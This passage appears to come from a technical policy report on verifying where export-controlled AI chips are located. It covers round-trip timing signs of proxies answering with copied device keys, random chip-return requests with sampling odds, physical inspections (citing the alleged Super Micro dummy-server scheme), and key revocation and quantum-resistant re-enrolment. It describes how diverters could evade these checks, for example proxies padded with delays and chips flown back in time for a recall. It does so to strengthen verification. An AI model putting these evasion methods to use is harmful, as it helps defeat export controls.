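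### Signs of a proxy

| Sign | Innocent cause | Strength as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting step in one chip's usual round-trip time | New cabling, internet provider or firmware | Weak, but moderate if the network has not changed |
| Replies steadier than those of similar chips | The chip is idle | Weak |
| Replies faster than that model can sign | New firmware, or a bad reference measurement | Strong once the verifier has ruled these out |
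| Many identities at one network address | Several GPUs share a server, and a whole site can share a gateway | Almost none |
| Many identities whose replies queue behind one another | A gateway that handles messages one at a time | Moderate |
| One identity in two distant places | A faulty landmark, or a factory error that gave two chips the same key | Very strong |

IAPS credits the researcher Lennart Heim with the idea of watching for a sudden change in a chip's usual response time, which may mean that someone has moved the chip. A proxy at the registered address leaves the network path unchanged, but it may sign faster or slower than the chip, which would also change the response time.

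To separate signing time from network delay, the landmark can send an ordinary ping with each signed challenge and subtract the ping's round-trip time from that of the signed reply. If a chip takes 0.5 ms to sign, the difference is about 0.5 ms. New cabling changes both times equally, so it doesn't affect the difference. If a proxy that signs in 0.1 ms answers instead, the difference falls by 0.4 ms. If single measurements of the difference have a standard deviation of 0.2 ms, the average of 100 independent measurements has a standard deviation of 0.02 ms, so the verifier would easily detect this drop. The owner can hide it by programming the proxy to wait 0.4 ms, so the absence of a drop does not rule out a proxy.

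Replies that come too fast are better evidence, because congestion can only slow replies down. Suppose another chip of the same model has a registered address 50 km from its landmark. Light needs 0.33 ms for the round trip and the chip needs 0.5 ms to sign, so a reply from that chip at that address can't take less than 0.83 ms. If a valid reply arrives in 0.6 ms, either the signer is closer to the landmark than the registered address is, or it signs faster than that model should. The verifier needs its own chip of the same model, running the same firmware, to measure the signing time.

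A shared network address is only weak evidence of a proxy, but a landmark can test whether many chip identities share one processor by sending challenges to 1,000 of them at the same moment. Real chips sign in parallel, whereas a single processor core that needs 0.1 ms per signature would take 100 ms to sign all 1,000 challenges. A proxy with 64 cores would finish in 1.6 ms, which is within the 2 ms of slack in the running example, so the test catches only proxies with too few cores to finish within the slack.

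Seeing one identity in two places is the nearest thing to proof. Suppose chip X passes at landmark A, which puts it within r_A km of A, and a time Δt later it passes at landmark B, which puts it within r_B km of B. If the landmarks are D km apart and u is the fastest speed at which anyone could carry the chip, a single chip can pass both only if:

D − r_A − r_B ≤ u × Δt

A 3 ms reply puts the responding machine within 450 km of the landmark. If two landmarks 2,000 km apart each get a 3 ms reply, those two areas are at least 1,100 km apart, and an airliner at 900 km/h would need 73 minutes to cross the gap. Two passes within an hour would mean that two machines can answer as chip X, but would not show which one, if either, is the real chip.

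A careful owner would prevent the distant chip from contacting the landmarks. But a customer who rents time on the chip may request an attestation from it and have an online service check the report. If that service shared its logs with the verifier, they could show chip X abroad while the proxy was still passing the delay checks at home.

Chips that stop reporting also deserve suspicion, according to IAPS. An owner who tried and failed to extract keys from some chips might report those chips as broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, an owner of 1,000 chips would replace four or five in a year. An owner who reported 40 failures would need to explain them, though failure rates at one centre may not hold elsewhere. The registry can ask owners to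 hand in the failed chips.

Most of these signs justify only a closer look. Suppose that, in the earlier registry of 10,000 chips, proxies answer for all 200 chips that owners have diverted, and a sign appears for half the proxies and 1% of honest chips. It would flag 100 proxies and 98 honest chips, so an accusation based on the sign alone would be wrong about half the time.

### Asking for the chip itself

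A proxy cannot hand over chip X. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the owner of each selected chip 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. A chip that is missing, late or shows signs of tampering would lead to further investigation or an audit. Nobody currently uses this method for export controls.

If a share d of a fleet is gone and the verifier requests n chips at random, every request must happen to pick a chip that is still there for the diversion to go unnoticed. The chance of that is:

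(1 − d)^n

With 10% of the fleet gone, 30 requests miss the diversion with probability 0.9^30, or about 4%.

| Share of the fleet gone | Chance that 30 requests find a missing chip | Requests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 29 |
| 5% | 79% | 59 |
| 2% | 45% | 149 |
| 1% | 26% | 299 |

The formula treats each request as independent, which is close enough for a large fleet. In a small fleet, the verifier is more likely to pick a missing chip than the formula predicts, because it never asks for the same chip twice. If 10 out of 100 chips are missing, 30 requests have only a 2.3% chance of picking none of them. However, if chip X is the only one missing out of 1,000, 30 requests have a 3% chance of picking it.

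The calculation also assumes that a diverted chip never comes back in time. A flight of 3,000 km takes about four hours, so an owner with 48 hours could collect the requested chip from abroad and post it from the permitted city. If owners manage this for half the diverted chips, a verifier that requests 30 chips from a fleet with 10% missing would fail to detect the diversion 21% of the time instead of 4%. Avellar and Grunewald would require an established courier such as DHL or FedEx, to make it harder to ship from somewhere else. The verifier could also have the courier collect the chip from the registered address within a few hours of the request.

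Avellar and Grunewald expect returns to add only a small fraction to the swaps that data centres already make. Whether that holds depends on the size of the fleet, because ordinary replacements increase as a fleet grows but the number of requests needed hardly changes. An owner of 100,000 chips replaces about 450 a year at the rate in their source, so 30 requests would add 7%. For an owner of 1,000 chips, 30 requests would be more than six times the usual number of replacements. A stock of loan chips, which they also suggest, would matter most to small owners.

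The embassy would need secure storage and trained staff, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. They warn that an owner might send in a replica, or a different chip carrying chip X's serial number. Reading the label would not reveal either substitution. Staff should put the chip into their own server and have it produce a signature and run a heavy computation. Another GPU of the same model would have a different key in its fuses, so it could not sign as chip X. A cheap board loaded with a copy of chip X's key could sign, but it would fail the computation. If the manufacturer recorded a hardware fingerprint before sale, staff can also check the chip against it, on a machine the owner does not control.

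The verifier can find diverted chips with fewer return requests by choosing chips whose records show signs of a proxy. In the registry of 10,000 chips, about half of those flagged this way are not at their declared locations, so five requests drawn from the flagged group would miss every diverted chip only about 3% of the time. The verifier should still choose some chips at random from the whole registry, because otherwise owners whose proxies leave no signs would never receive a request.

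### Inspections and the replica servers

Inspectors can visit chips that have never been online, which timing cannot locate, but they can be shown fakes. A March 2026 indictment alleges that three men affiliated with Super Micro conspired to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China through a company in Southeast Asia. They allegedly put dummy servers in the warehouses where that company was supposedly storing its purchases. According to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*, they allegedly prepared the dummies again when the Commerce Department planned its own inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded two people using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers between genuine boxes and dummies.

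One of the two was allegedly Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that he allegedly helped stage the dummies in December 2025 and made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald note that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm.

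Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. His sentencing is due in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has moved to March 2027 (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). The third man, Ruei-Tsang Chang, had not appeared in court by October. Super Micro is not a defendant, and it said in August that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. Sun's plea makes the account of the dummies more credible, but it does not settle the charges against the other two.

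Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of everyone they meet against a list submitted beforehand, look for tampered labels and test whether the equipment works. Inspectors should also wait until they arrive to choose which serial numbers to test, so that the owner cannot prepare a few genuine servers. The sampling table also applies here. At a site with 1,000 registered chips, testing 29 at random gives a 95% chance of finding a fake if one chip in ten is missing.

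An owner with copied keys could make an empty case appear to produce a valid signature by connecting it to a proxy in the next room. The inspector should therefore disconnect each chosen server from the building's network, attach a trusted computer and run the same two tests as the embassy.

Video is cheaper but provides weaker evidence. Software can now generate convincing fake footage in real time, so Avellar and Grunewald propose that the auditor give unexpected instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. They also want cameras that sign their footage with a built-in key. But the owner has the camera as well as the chip, and a laboratory that can extract a key from the chip might be able to extract the camera's key too.

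### Giving a chip a new key

When the verifier has good reason to think someone copied chip X's key, it can revoke the key, meaning it stops accepting the key's signatures. Both the proxy and an honest chip X would then fail verification. Revocation also doesn't affect a chip already running abroad. Its main effect is to make the owner present the chip to get it back on the register.

Replacing a key is harder than revoking it, because the manufacturer has to know that the new key belongs to chip X. While the old key is still trustworthy, the chip can vouch for its own replacement:

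1. Chip X generates a new key pair inside its security processor and keeps the private half there.
2. It uses the old device key to sign the new public key, together with a fresh challenge from the manufacturer.
3. The manufacturer checks the signature and certifies the new public key.
4. The registry records the new key and stops accepting the old one.

Anyone with a copy of the old key can carry out the same steps. A proxy would generate a new key pair, sign the public key with chip X's old key and receive a genuine certificate. The registry would then list the proxy's key as chip X's, and a switch to quantum-resistant signatures would protect that key from everyone else. Re-enrolling a chip after someone else has obtained its old key can therefore be worse than not re-enrolling it.

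To prevent this after a public-key break, the verifier needs to set a deadline well before anyone is likely to have a large enough quantum computer. Any chip that misses the deadline has to be brought in physically. The verifier should also keep its own record of when each chip enrolled and protect it with a quantum-resistant signature, since an attacker could later forge an elliptic-curve signature and backdate an entry.

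Early enrolment does not help if the owner has already extracted the key, and the owner could later extract the new key in the same way. The verifier can only estimate what share of enrolled keys belong to proxies. If it recalls 30 newly enrolled chips at random and all 30 arrive in time with the new private key inside, it can be 95% confident that the share is below about 10%, assuming that no owner flew a chip back for the recall.

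| What has happened | What the verifier stops accepting | How an honest chip X gets back on the register |
|---|---|---|
| Someone extracted chip X's key | Chip X's device key | The manufacturer enrols a new key with the chip in hand |
| Someone stole the issuing key | Certificates signed with the issuing key | The manufacturer signs a new certificate for the public key already in the registry |
| A public-key break looks possible within years | Nothing yet | The chip enrols a quantum-resistant key, using the old key to vouch for it |
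| A public-key break has happened | All elliptic-curve device keys | The chip proves itself with a symmetric secret that the manufacturer recorded, or comes in physically |

Physically returning chips would be too slow a way to move a whole fleet to new keys. At 30 chips a year, an owner of 1,000 chips would need about 33 years. The best time to enrol a quantum-resistant key is at the factory, before any owner has the chip.

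### Which chips can change their keys

A chip can adopt a new signature scheme only if its firmware can run the scheme and its security processor has somewhere to keep the new key. This may not require writable storage, because new firmware could in principle derive an ML-DSA key from a fuse secret, as the H100 already does for its attestation key. Whether Nvidia's design allows this is not public.

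A manufacturer's claim of quantum-resistant support may cover only part of what a location check needs. The buyer should ask separately about:

- the signature on the attestation;
- the certificates that connect it to the manufacturer's root key;
- the check that the chip makes before it runs new firmware, which may be permanent.

If only the firmware check is quantum-resistant, an attacker who breaks elliptic-curve keys can still sign as chip X. If only the attestation is quantum-resistant, the attacker can forge a certificate for a different key or load firmware that misuses chip X's own key.

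Caliptra, an open design for a chip's root of trust, was started by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Since version 2.0 it has included hardware for ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant signature scheme. The SPDM standard, which Nvidia's devices use, added quantum-resistant signatures in version 1.4. A particular AI chip may still not use them. The evidence on Nvidia's GPUs suggests they sign with P-384, an elliptic curve, so a verifier should treat the H100, H200 and B200 as elliptic-curve devices unless Nvidia documents otherwise for the exact model and firmware.

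For chips whose keys nobody can change, the verifier can keep timing replies after a public-key break, but should count each pass only as evidence that some machine is nearby. The verifier then has to identify the chips through return requests and inspections, at a rate taken from the sampling table. An owner of 1,000 such chips who has to prove every year that no more than 1% are missing would face 299 returns or on-site tests if the requests are independent, and about 258 if no chip is picked twice. Replacing the oldest chips may be cheaper for both sides than that many returns or tests.
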